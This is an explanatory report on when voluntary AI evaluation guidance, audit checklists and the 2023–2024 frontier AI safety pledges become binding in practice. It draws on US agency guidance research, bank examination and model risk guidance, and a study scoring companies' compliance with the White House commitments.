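# Whether voluntary AI evaluation guidance and audit checklists become binding in practice

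## The documents, and what it means for one to bind in practice

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before and after release, and governments, standards bodies and audit groups publish documents on how to do this. Some cover evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Others cover audits, in which someone other than the responsible team checks whether a company's claims or controls meet stated criteria. The documents matter most for frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train models at or near the highest level of capability.

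Few of these documents are law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) counts statutes passed by legislatures and regulations adopted by executive bodies as hard law. It counts standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles as soft law, and most of these come from industry, non-profit organisations and standards bodies. Government guidance is also soft law when it explains how to do something without making it a legal duty. Departing from soft law does not in itself breach a legal duty, but a regulator, customer or court may still hold it against a company.

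### Five kinds of document

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, released draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on testing language models with benchmarks that software runs and scores. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, wrote the draft. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI drew on that work with American developers and wrote for technical staff at developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. CAISI called the practices preliminary, took comments until 31 March and hoped for "voluntary adoption".

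Other governments have used NIST's draft without waiting for a final version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of the AI institutes of nine countries and the European Union, completed its *Best Practice* (2026) in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes this as the network's first guidance. It takes much of its content from the initial version of the NIST draft and adapts it for third-party evaluators. NIST has meanwhile moved on to other kinds of test. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened a draft for comment on 24 November, concerns uplift, the help that a model adds to what a user could do without it. "SI" is short for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST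 Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to match.

Independent experts drafted the European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models. Providers may rely on it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) is a first draft of a technical standard, written for NIST and addressed to any organisation that provides or uses products containing AI. NIST will submit the finished text to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in the international subcommittee for AI standards. If both the committee and the subcommittee accept the project, the usual consensus process will begin, with NIST as one of many participants.

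Inspectors need their own documents. For example, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, writes the Comptroller's Handbook for its examiners. Banks also read it to learn what the examiners will look for.

An audit checklist itemizes the audit criteria, which are the requirements an auditor judges a company against. Researchers have proposed a similar template, called the audit card, for reports on AI evaluations. The Japanese government already uses check sheets when it buys generative AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 procurement guideline that puts testing requirements on such sheets, with verification steps before release and after any major update to the model.

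### Shall, should and may

Standards committees give a few verbs fixed meanings. Amironesei and Dunietz follow the international convention, in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission, while "can" means only that something is technically possible.

A requirement in this sense is something a company's model documentation must meet for the company to claim truthfully that it conforms to the standard. A company that makes no such claim does not have to meet the requirements. Amironesei and Dunietz add that "shall" carries no regulatory intent and is not an order from the federal government. They present their advice on organising documentation work as recommendations and put the requirements in templates for the finished documents, which an outsider can check field by field.

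A disclaimer of this kind expresses its writers' intentions but doesn't limit what anyone else does with the document. A large customer can write conformity into a contract, which makes every "shall" a condition of sale without any change to the standard. The same caution applies to the executive order of June 2026, in which President Trump asked developers to let the government examine certain models before release. The order is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to the text quoted in CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment*. That wording describes the order's legal force and leaves open what officials do when a developer declines.

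Drafters outside standards committees choose their verbs more freely. The network of AI institutes mostly writes "should", but on elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability so that a test does not underrate it), it tells evaluators that they "must ensure" that the performance they observe is realistic. Because this is a best-practice document, "must" adds emphasis rather than an obligation.

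Putting advice in a checklist changes its effect even when the wording stays mild. Someone at the company has to explain any item that a report marks "not met". Some advice converts to a checklist item with little loss of meaning. The network recommends that evaluators who score answers automatically validate the scores against human judgement on a representative sample, and an auditor could write this as "automated scores validated against human judgement: met or not met". Other advice is harder to convert. The network says that how far an evaluator should hold prompts constant across models depends on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. An auditor whose checklist required the "same prompts for every model" would mark down an evaluator who had varied them for a good reason.

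### Mandatory words outside the law

Schwab and colleagues have measured how far wording and legal status diverge in AI provisions. Their August 2026 working paper covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union. They read 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in the original texts and found 382 provisions on four subjects: systemic risk assessment, evaluation and verification, prohibitions together with the monitoring of breaches, and serious incident reporting. For each provision, they recorded the legal status of the document and, separately, the force of the language.

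| Wording of the provision | Number |
|---|---|
| "Should", from a body without enforcement powers | 126 |
| "Should", from a body with enforcement powers | 55 |
| "Must" | 94 |
| Standing duty of a public institution | 27 |
| Prohibition, such as "shall not" | 64 |
| Duty to report | 9 |
| Permission | 7 |

Most of the 94 "must" requirements are not legally binding. Across all types of wording, 85 provisions, or 22 percent, are legally binding. The share is far smaller for evaluation and verification, where Schwab and colleagues count six binding provisions out of 136. Only two of those six apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's AI Framework Act.

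The finding about "must" should be read with caution, because the paper gives no exact share for "most" and some of the 94 come from bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria that no parliament has passed. A pending bill is meant to become law, so its "must" differs from one in a guideline that was never meant to have legal force. The researchers also made one record per section of a document, so their counts measure how dense the text is rather than how strong the duties are. Language models helped to extract 471 of the 587 records (the total includes findings that a jurisdiction had no rule), though a researcher checked each provision against the source. The sample excludes voluntary industry commitments, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

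The largest limit, which Schwab and colleagues acknowledge, is that they coded what documents require and did not observe whether the people addressed treat a weak-looking obligation as binding. On that point they have a handful of expert accounts. A Japanese interviewee told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". An expert reviewer of the findings on the United Arab Emirates described a 2026 guidance note from the central bank as hard law in practice, because a licensed institution that ignores it risks its licence. The account from Canada was the opposite, that the country's voluntary code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it. With roughly one informant per country, this evidence cannot show how common either outcome is, but it does show that the verb and the legal label are not enough to establish whether a document binds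 in practice.

### A test for binding in practice

A document binds in practice, or creates a de facto obligation, if it is not law but someone with power over a company imposes a penalty, delay or loss when the company ignores it or meets it in another way. Each part of that definition can be observed.

The clearest sign that a document binds in practice is that a company refused to follow it and then lost a licence, a contract or several months, and an observer can name the person or body that imposed the loss. The account from the Emirates falls a little short of this because it describes a risk to a bank's licence but names no bank that lost one.

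A related sign that a document binds in practice is that officials or auditors reject a company's own method, even when it achieves the same end, because it isn't the one in the document. Drafters can make this less likely by inviting organisations to design their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST's August 2026 draft framework gives organisations a four-stage process for building their own evaluations instead of a single fixed test. An auditor would find it hard to fault a company for using its own test under that guidance.

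Officials and auditors are also using the document as a rule if they cite it in an inspection report, audit opinion or rejection letter as the reason for an adverse finding. Finally, companies change what they do because of the document. An observer can infer this from the timing of the changes and the reasons companies give, but the strongest evidence is a change that a company had argued against.

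Penalties for refusing and the rejection of alternatives make up the definition of binding, so they carry more weight than citations and changed conduct, which can have other explanations. An examiner may cite guidance for convenience when the real ground is a statute, and a company may follow advice because it is good. If every company complies, nobody has tested what happens to one that refuses, and full compliance is consistent with both heavy pressure and no pressure. The useful evidence is then what the people with power have threatened, and whether companies that disliked the document followed it anyway.

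This is also why wide adoption is weak evidence that a document binds in practice. Many stakeholders, especially in industry, have told NIST that standard documentation for AI models would save time, effort and expertise. Suppose every developer adopted documentation templates for that reason. A developer that later dropped them would lose only those savings, so using the templates would be common practice but not an obligation.

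Chile's national consumer agency recommended openness about the use of AI, industry resisted at first, and chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed. The early resistance suggests that companies did not adopt the practice only because it was convenient. But the researchers report no company that suffered for refusing, so the case shows that the recommendation had influence without proving that it was binding.

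### How a document gains force

Whatever force a voluntary document has comes from someone who can grant or withhold something that a company needs. Governments can do this without passing a law. Faveri and colleagues contrast the "power of the pen", meaning legislation and regulation, with the "power of the purse", which includes procurement requirements, tax policy and research grants. Counting private parties as well, there are six main routes:

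- At an approval gate, a company needs permission before it can proceed, and the officials who grant permission judge the application by the guidance. (Outsiders cannot check how close the American testing framework comes to this, because the White House had not published the text it finalised in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).)
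- Under repeated examination, a company that set guidance aside faces the same officials at the next inspection, a pressure that the law scholar Nicholas Parrillo documented in interviews about American agencies.
- Through enforcement of a promise, a company says publicly that it follows a document, and a consumer protection authority treats a departure as deception.
- By reference in a statute, legislators name the document, either as a duty or as a safe harbour that protects a company from liability if it followed the named standard.
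- As the standard of care in a lawsuit, the document helps a court to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done.
- Through the demands of buyers and insurers, a company that does not conform loses the contract or pays more for its cover.

Cybersecurity is the usual precedent for the last route. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at the security company Noma Security, told CPO Magazine that NIST's voluntary cybersecurity frameworks "gain teeth" once procurement, audits, insurers, customers and regulators expect them. She speaks from experience in the trade and gives no count of companies that lost business, so her remark describes how voluntary guidance can become binding but not how strong the effect is. In the same article, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck noted that Congress could tie the government's pre-release review of frontier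 models to eligibility for federal contracts, export approvals, or both, but had not yet done so.

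## Agency guidance and bank examination

American federal agencies have issued voluntary guidance for decades, and companies have long complained that they cannot ignore it. To bind the public, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule and answer public comments before the rule takes effect, a process called notice and comment. It can issue guidance without those steps because guidance only describes how the agency expects to use its discretion. A company that prefers another way of complying should get a fair hearing. Estimates for a given agency range from 20 to 200 pages of guidance for every page of regulation, according to Nicholas Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019).

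To find out whether companies get that hearing, Parrillo interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, most of them for 60 to 90 minutes and without a fixed questionnaire. Career officials made up 26 percent, people in industry 48 percent, and staff of non-profit organisations and unions 19 percent. About half of the interviewees were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Experts on workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, federal health programmes and banking each made up between 4 and 11 percent.

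He found his interviewees by asking well-connected insiders for names, then asking the people they named for more. This is a sensible way to study a subject that nobody has mapped, but it doesn't give a random sample. The interviews can show which pressures exist and where they are strong, but not how often companies give in. The evidence on banks, which matters most here, comes from between five and fifteen people.

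### Why companies follow guidance

The most direct pressure comes from approval requirements. Parrillo finds that a company follows guidance more closely when it badly needs the approval, when the outcome is uncertain, when a second application would be expensive, and when officials can take as long as they like. Drug companies face all of these conditions. They commit tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to clinical studies before the FDA rules on the results. A former FDA official said that when a company asks to depart from the guidance, the agency often answers "you can, but it will be a review issue". The company then learns whether its studies are acceptable only after paying for them. A trade association official said that companies seeking approval follow even draft guidance almost without exception.

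Companies regulated by the EPA follow its guidance more closely when delay would hurt them. Carmakers do what the certifying office asks because they cannot ship a new model until the agency certifies its emissions. A delay of a year or two is too short to sue over but long enough for a competitor to get ahead. A pulp mill renewing its air permit keeps the old permit while the EPA decides, so it can argue without being hurt by the delay. Pesticide makers follow guidance closely until the EPA registers their product. After that, the agency can cancel the registration only through a lengthy proceeding, and an EPA official told Parrillo that manufacturers are then in a strong position to refuse further requests.

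A company may also follow guidance to protect its relationship with officials. If an agency watches it continuously, and the law is so complicated that the company will inevitably break some part of it, the company wants officials to see its mistakes as honest ones. Following guidance is an easy way to earn that trust. Some statistical evidence suggests that a good record helps. Parrillo cites a study of environmental permits in six states in the 1990s, which found that companies with fewer violations got their permits sooner. But several of his interviewees thought that drug and device companies exaggerate the danger of annoying the FDA. One said that the reviewers who judge a new drug won't know that its maker is in a dispute with the agency's enforcement staff. Even an unfounded fear can change what a company does, but that alone does not make the guidance binding in practice.

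Pressure to follow guidance also comes from inside companies. In 1991 new federal sentencing guidelines encouraged companies to set up compliance programmes, and prosecutors later made them a condition of settlements. Large companies hired compliance officers by the hundred. Many of these officers are not lawyers, and a former senior Federal Reserve official said that they "don't care" whether a policy comes from a regulation or from guidance. In drug companies, the regulatory affairs department, which manages relations with the FDA, tends to treat any disagreement with the agency as a failure. The general counsel of a Fortune 500 company could not remember anyone asking whether the company might decline to follow a guidance document. When nobody inside a company raises that question, officials don't have to impose a penalty, so outside observers will find no record of one.

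The remaining incentive is fear of enforcement, which varies widely in strength. A company weighs the chance that the agency will notice noncompliance, the cost of the proceeding even if it wins, the chance of losing, and the sanction. Sanctions that can close a business have the most effect. The Department of Health and Human Services excludes three to four thousand people and firms a year from Medicare and other federal health programmes, and some hospitals have shut soon afterwards. The workplace safety agency, by contrast, has so few inspectors that the average employer can expect a visit about once in seventy years. Large fines can matter less than their size suggests. An interviewee who had worked in consumer finance said that most fines regulators impose on banks are "not material" to them.

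The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) provides the best test of this account because it issues guidance to both banks and non-banks. It oversees about 150 large banks and more than 15,000 other financial firms, such as payday lenders and debt collectors. Someone who had held senior posts there told Parrillo that banks read its guidance and usually act on it, while the other firms resist changing their practices and often "hope the agency will never find them". Those firms do not need a federal regulator's permission to merge or expand, many never face an examination, and fewer of them employ compliance staff. The wording of the guidance cannot explain the difference. This evidence comes from one person, with partial support from a former CFPB official. The larger and more sophisticated non-banks are an exception and tend to behave like banks.

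### Why officials refuse exceptions

None of these pressures would bind a company that could easily get an exception, but officials often refuse to grant one. Parrillo attributes most refusals to ordinary features of office work.

Officials avoid making exceptions to guidance in large part because an exception gives one company an advantage, and rivals who followed the guidance complain. Adam Kushner, who ran civil enforcement at the EPA, used to tell companies that they might find the penalty policy arbitrary but that he applied it the same way to everyone. Members of Congress, journalists and campaigners also look for signs of favouritism, and an official who has followed the guidance can cite it in their defence. Officials also expect that one exception will lead many other companies to ask for the same. A former official who had worked on Medicare said that her colleagues thought "saying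 'no' to everybody is fair".

An agency can meet these worries with what Parrillo calls principled flexibility, which means giving written reasons for each exception and then offering the same treatment to any company in the same position. This takes staff time that many offices do not have. The company has to make a case for its alternative, and officials have to investigate that case themselves rather than take it on trust. An airline trade association official said that when an aviation circular sets out one acceptable method of compliance, that method instantly becomes the most attractive one, because an airline that wants to use another must repeat the research and testing for it.

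Hierarchy adds to the rigidity. A junior official usually needs a superior's consent to depart from guidance, and the superior has less time and often less technical knowledge. Managers are also reluctant to overrule staff they need to keep. Many of the staff are scientists, who do not naturally distinguish between a rule and a recommendation. Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre, said that she and others were "always having to correct" people on this point.

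Checklists make guidance harder to depart from and harder to change. The Army Corps of Engineers decides about 45,000 times a year whether the Clean Water Act covers a piece of land. To handle that volume, the Corps turned guidance issued under President George W. Bush into a form for field staff to complete. The Obama administration later published draft guidance that took a different view. In some agencies a draft alone is enough to change what staff do, but according to an official at an environmental group, the Corps's field staff carried on as before. They still had the old form, and any departure from it would have been obvious to the landowner. At the FDA, a former senior lawyer blamed the volume of applications for an excessive "checklist" approach in the office that approves generic drugs, though two other interviewees thought the office was fairly flexible.

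A few interviewees described officials who held to guidance only because they believed it was right. Parrillo finds this reason the hardest to excuse, because an agency that has made up its mind and does not want to hear alternatives should write a regulation and let the public comment first.

### The charge of deliberate coercion

The law scholar Robert Anthony had argued more harshly in 1992 that agencies often meant to compel companies through guidance, and that the disclaimers helped them do it. In his view, an agency could tell a court that it had kept an open mind, even though a company that needed its permit had no real choice but to comply. Anthony's article became the most influential work on the subject, and 193 law review articles cited it between 2003 and 2017.

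Parrillo agrees with Anthony that companies are under pressure to follow guidance, but disagrees that officials intend to coerce them. Congress created the approval requirements, inspections and penalties that push companies to follow the guidance, whatever the official who wrote it intended. Senior officials no doubt know this, but if knowing it amounted to an intention to coerce, most agencies could never issue guidance, and he thinks that cannot be right.

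This answer shows that guidance can coerce without bad faith, but it is weaker evidence that bad faith is rare. Of the 135 interviewees, 93 were current or former agency officials, who may be inclined to think well of their colleagues (though many now represent industry). Anthony's account also fits reasonably well an official who chooses guidance over a regulation because it is quicker and expects companies to comply anyway. Parrillo considers that case and replies that the objection is really about which policies are important enough to need a regulation, a test that the courts abandoned decades ago.

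A company that loses two years waiting for a permit is harmed whether or not anyone intended the delay. Motive matters more in choosing a remedy, because telling officials not to coerce anyone will do little if the obstacle is that no one has the time or authority to consider an alternative.

An agency may lawfully order its frontline officials to follow a manual to the letter, provided that companies can reach a more senior official with the power to approve a different approach. The law scholar Peter Strauss has recommended this arrangement. Companies also have reasons to like it, since airlines complain about inspectors who disagree with one another, and companies with sites in several regions complain to the FDA about uneven treatment.

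The arrangement depends on companies being willing to appeal, and many are not. The FDA has only a handful of reviewers for many kinds of product, so a company that appeals a reviewer's decision will probably face the same reviewer on its next application. A former senior FDA official publicly urged companies to tell him about unfair treatment, but he received only a couple of complaints a year. Companies that are unwilling to appeal must therefore, in practice, follow a manual that was written to bind the staff.

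### How a bank examination works

Bank supervision involves nearly all of these pressures. Depending on its charter and size, an American bank answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and often to more than one. The CFPB covers consumer protection at large banks. Examiners typically visit every one to three years. A team spends perhaps three weeks at the bank, where it can read any internal document and question any employee. It then meets the bank's officers and writes a report. The largest banks have examiners on site all year.

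Examiners can compare a bank's policies with the sound practice described in guidance. When something falls short, an examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding directing the bank's management or board to correct the problem. Examiners follow up on it later. The finding carries no fine, but a bank that responds poorly may get a lower supervisory rating, which can delay a merger or a new branch. If serious problems persist, the regulator can impose fines, remove officers and, ultimately, revoke the charter the bank needs to operate.

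A former senior Federal Reserve official who later counseled financial institutions told Parrillo that no bank complies with every regulation all the time, so a bank needs its examiners to believe that it tries. The official therefore advised that when an examiner asks whether a bank has seen a guidance document, the bank should never reply that "it was only guidance". The official gave this advice despite knowing that examiners could not cite a bank merely for departing from guidance.

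Banks sometimes defer to statements that are much less official than agency guidance. One examiner criticised a bank by citing an article he had written for the Federal Reserve's magazine. The bank's advisers thought this improper, but the bank did not want to fight its examiner. One agency can also pressure a bank to resolve a dispute with another. When a bank disputed certain demands from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency refused to let the bank grow until it settled.

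Banks will give up only so much business to satisfy a regulator. A former consumer finance manager estimated that a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million was not worth antagonising a regulator over, while one worth $100 million might be. She added that many services that could help poorer customers are among the smaller lines of business, so guidance meant to reduce a bank's risk can stop banks from offering them at all.

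Because supervisory ratings are confidential, outsiders seldom learn what a particular bank lost by ignoring a particular guidance document. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the recollections of advisers and former officials. Leveraged lending is an exception, because researchers could examine the loans.

### The leveraged lending guidance of 2013

A leveraged loan goes to a company that already carries heavy debt, often to pay for a buyout. After the financial crisis, the three main bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC) worried about how freely banks were making these loans, and in March 2013 they issued the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*. In its best-known passage, they wrote that total debt above six times a borrower's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation "raises concerns" for most industries.

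The guidance did not explicitly forbid loans above that level, but practitioners still described it as an order. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025), for example, writes that it "required" banks to adopt a definition of leveraged lending that met the regulators' criteria. On 7 November 2014, the regulators published answers to frequently asked questions to clarify how they would apply the guidance.

In *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2017), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found that the guidance mainly affected the large banks under the closest supervision. These banks cut their leveraged lending only after the regulators had clarified what they wanted. The text alone is hard to credit for this pattern, because the original guidance had been public for more than a year and a half before the large banks reacted,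 and it applied to less closely supervised banks too. Supervision is a better explanation, since the banks with the most to lose from displeasing an examiner responded most once they knew what examiners wanted.

Kim, Plosser and Santos found that the loan business moved to lenders outside the banking system, and that these lenders then borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund the loans. Some of the risk may therefore have returned to the banks, so the guidance changed what banks did without clearly making the financial system safer. Banking Dive also links the banks' retreat to the opportunity for private credit firms, which lend directly to companies.

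In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the 2013 leveraged-loan guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Agencies must send such rules to Congress before they take effect, and the regulators had never done so, as American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance* recounts. The Act's definition of a rule includes policy statements that have no legal force, so the GAO could reach this conclusion without deciding whether banks could safely ignore the guidance.

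The regulators responded to the wider complaint in 2021 with a regulation on the role of supervisory guidance. It confirms that guidance lacks the force of law and bars examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with it, including through a matter requiring attention. The regulators also said they would limit their use of numerical thresholds like the six-times ratio. Examiners may still cite guidance in writing as an example of safe and sound conduct.

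The 2021 regulation may not have changed much. The former Federal Reserve official who warned banks in 2016 or 2017 never to say "it was only guidance" already assumed that examiners could not cite a departure from guidance alone. Banks deferred because they wanted goodwill on other matters, and the regulation does not affect that motive. It does give a bank a rule to quote if an examiner puts the criticism in writing.

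The leveraged lending guidance lasted eight years after the GAO's finding. The OCC and the FDIC rescinded it on 5 December 2025, along with the 2014 answers. They called it "overly restrictive" (RegReport, *Agencies rescind 12-years-old guidance on leveraged lending*, 2025) and agreed that it was a rule they should have sent to Congress. In their joint statement, they told banks to manage these loans according to general principles of safe and sound lending (OCC and FDIC, 2025). The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn from the guidance when White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* appeared. That matters for a banking group with a holding company, because the Federal Reserve supervises the holding company even where the OCC supervises the bank.

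Vivek Juneja, a JPMorgan analyst, predicted that business lending would grow faster as a result, perhaps sharply at some banks, according to Banking Dive. If closely supervised banks return to the riskiest loans, that would be further evidence that the guidance had held them back. However, interest rates and competition from private credit will make the effect hard to isolate.

### Model risk guidance from 2011 to 2026

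Bank regulators have also written guidance on testing models, which is a closer precedent for AI evaluation. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It dealt with losses a bank may suffer by relying on a wrong or misused model. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, and the OCC added a booklet on the subject to the Comptroller's Handbook. Banks and their service providers "relied heavily" on the guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

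The 2011 definition of a model covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates. It did not depend on the technique, so a credit model built with machine learning could fall under it, as older statistical models did.

The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which retains much of the earlier method. A bank that uses machine learning to predict which borrowers will default would normally validate the model before relying on it. Reviewers examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. If the model is too opaque to check from theory, they can use interpretability measures or compare it with other models. They then compare its predictions with what borrowers did. Once the model is in use, staff monitor whether changes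 in customers or markets have made it less accurate.

Throughout, the bank should subject the model to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The bank also keeps an inventory of its models. An examiner could start by choosing an important model from it and asking for the evidence behind that model.

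The new guidance denies much more explicitly than most that it is binding. It states that it sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew the handbook booklet and the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, so examiners lost their more detailed instructions at the same time.

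A footnote still allows regulators to act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. KPMG (2026) likewise explains in its summary that departing from the guidance will not in itself bring criticism, but inadequate risk management that leads to an unsafe practice will. An examiner then has to decide what counts as inadequate, and the guidance is the obvious place to look. The OCC addressed its announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to bank chief executives and to "All Examining Personnel".

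Something similar happens in the Department of Agriculture's organic food programme, which Parrillo studied. Its officials cannot warn a certifying body merely for ignoring guidance, but they can issue warnings under regulations they interpret in line with the guidance, and the certifiers follow it. It is too early to know whether bank examiners will work in the same way under the 2026 text. If a bank simplified its validation process and passed its next examination without difficulty, that would be good evidence that examiners do not work this way.

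The regulators excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) from the new guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their own governance to choose controls for these systems. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about such models.

The exclusion affects developers as well as banks. Under the guidance, banks should validate models they buy from outside suppliers, even when the supplier withholds the code or training data, and a bank doing so will ask the supplier for evidence. A company that sells a conventional credit model can expect such requests. A frontier developer that sells a bank a chatbot may get them too, but the 2026 guidance gives the bank no particular reason to make them.

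### What frontier AI lacks

Bank examiners have statutory power to read a bank's internal documents and question its staff, while CAISI needs a developer's agreement to test its models. A bank cannot operate without a charter, but a company needs no federal charter to train a frontier model. No federal body gives developers a confidential rating that affects their next merger, as examiners do for banks. Without these powers, officials who dislike how a developer has responded to guidance have few lawful ways to penalize the developer.

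Frontier AI developers also lack the years of routine contact that make banks anxious to keep their examiners' goodwill. The resident AI examiners that some have proposed would supply some of that contact, but they would have little leverage if they depended on the developer's consent. Bank examiners can be informal because banks know the regulator can escalate.

In other respects, developers are easier to influence than most companies. They are few and highly visible, and Parrillo's interviewees thought guidance worked better in an industry of a few large firms than in one with thousands of small ones. The closest match among his cases may be the large non-bank lender, which has no federal charter to lose but knows that regulators are watching and tends to follow guidance that smaller non-bank lenders ignore.

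## The safety pledges of 2023 and 2024 and how far companies kept them

The AI companies that made safety pledges to governments in 2023 and 2024 faced few of the pressures that make banks follow guidance, so their pledges should have been among the voluntary documents least likely to become binding in practice.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration secured eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

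The companies promised to have staff and outside experts probe their models for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish what each major new model can and cannot do, study risks to society, and help build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

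The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), does not name anyone to check whether the companies keep them. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) pointed out the omission on the day of the announcement. The White House accord of September 2026 is an attempt to fill this gap with outside auditors. The companies intended the 2023 commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

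On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 signatories included most of the large American developers as well as Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025. The framework would state which severe risks the company tests for, how it responds to them, and the thresholds at which they become intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

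The Seoul signatories did not agree to an outside check either. They promised to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in judging whether a company follows its framework. They could also change their approach if they published their reasons.

There was already reason to doubt such promises. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers had agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet provided access.

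### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check of the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned 30 passages from the commitments into yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the passage promised. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6 percent). The whole team settled the rest by discussion and traced much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

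One of the vaguest passages in the White House text reads "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". It doesn't define what counts as keeping the promise, so the researchers had to decide. They required a company to name such a team and show that it had the resources or authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because they had made trust and safety assessments part of preparing to launch a model and had authorised the teams to block malicious users. Adobe described an AI ethics engineering team and some of its work, but failed because the researchers found no clear evidence that the team had any power. OpenAI and Anthropic also failed. A looser definition, which the White House text allows, would have let more companies pass.

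The average score across all indicators was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 76.7 percent and Microsoft with 73.3 percent. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 22.9 percent, and ten of them scored zero. (The paper's abstract gives 17 percent, which is the average if Palantir scores zero. In the detailed results, Palantir gets full marks by default because, as far as the researchers know, it does not develop frontier models.) The average score was 34.4 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and about 35 percent for red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. They had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, since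 renamed CAISI, examine their models.

Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92.2 percent for marking AI-generated content, but those whose models produce no audio or images got full marks without doing anything. Palantir got half of its 14 points by default.

### What public documents can show

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies agreed to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and they have a good reason to keep some security evidence private. Anthropic did not get the point for restricting access to model weights because its policy described tools for managing access without saying that they covered the weights, though it may well have restricted access anyway. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could probably disclose more about security without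 helping an attacker, because at least one company met each of the security indicators.

A point is also limited evidence, because it shows that a company described a practice but not that the practice works. The researchers gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

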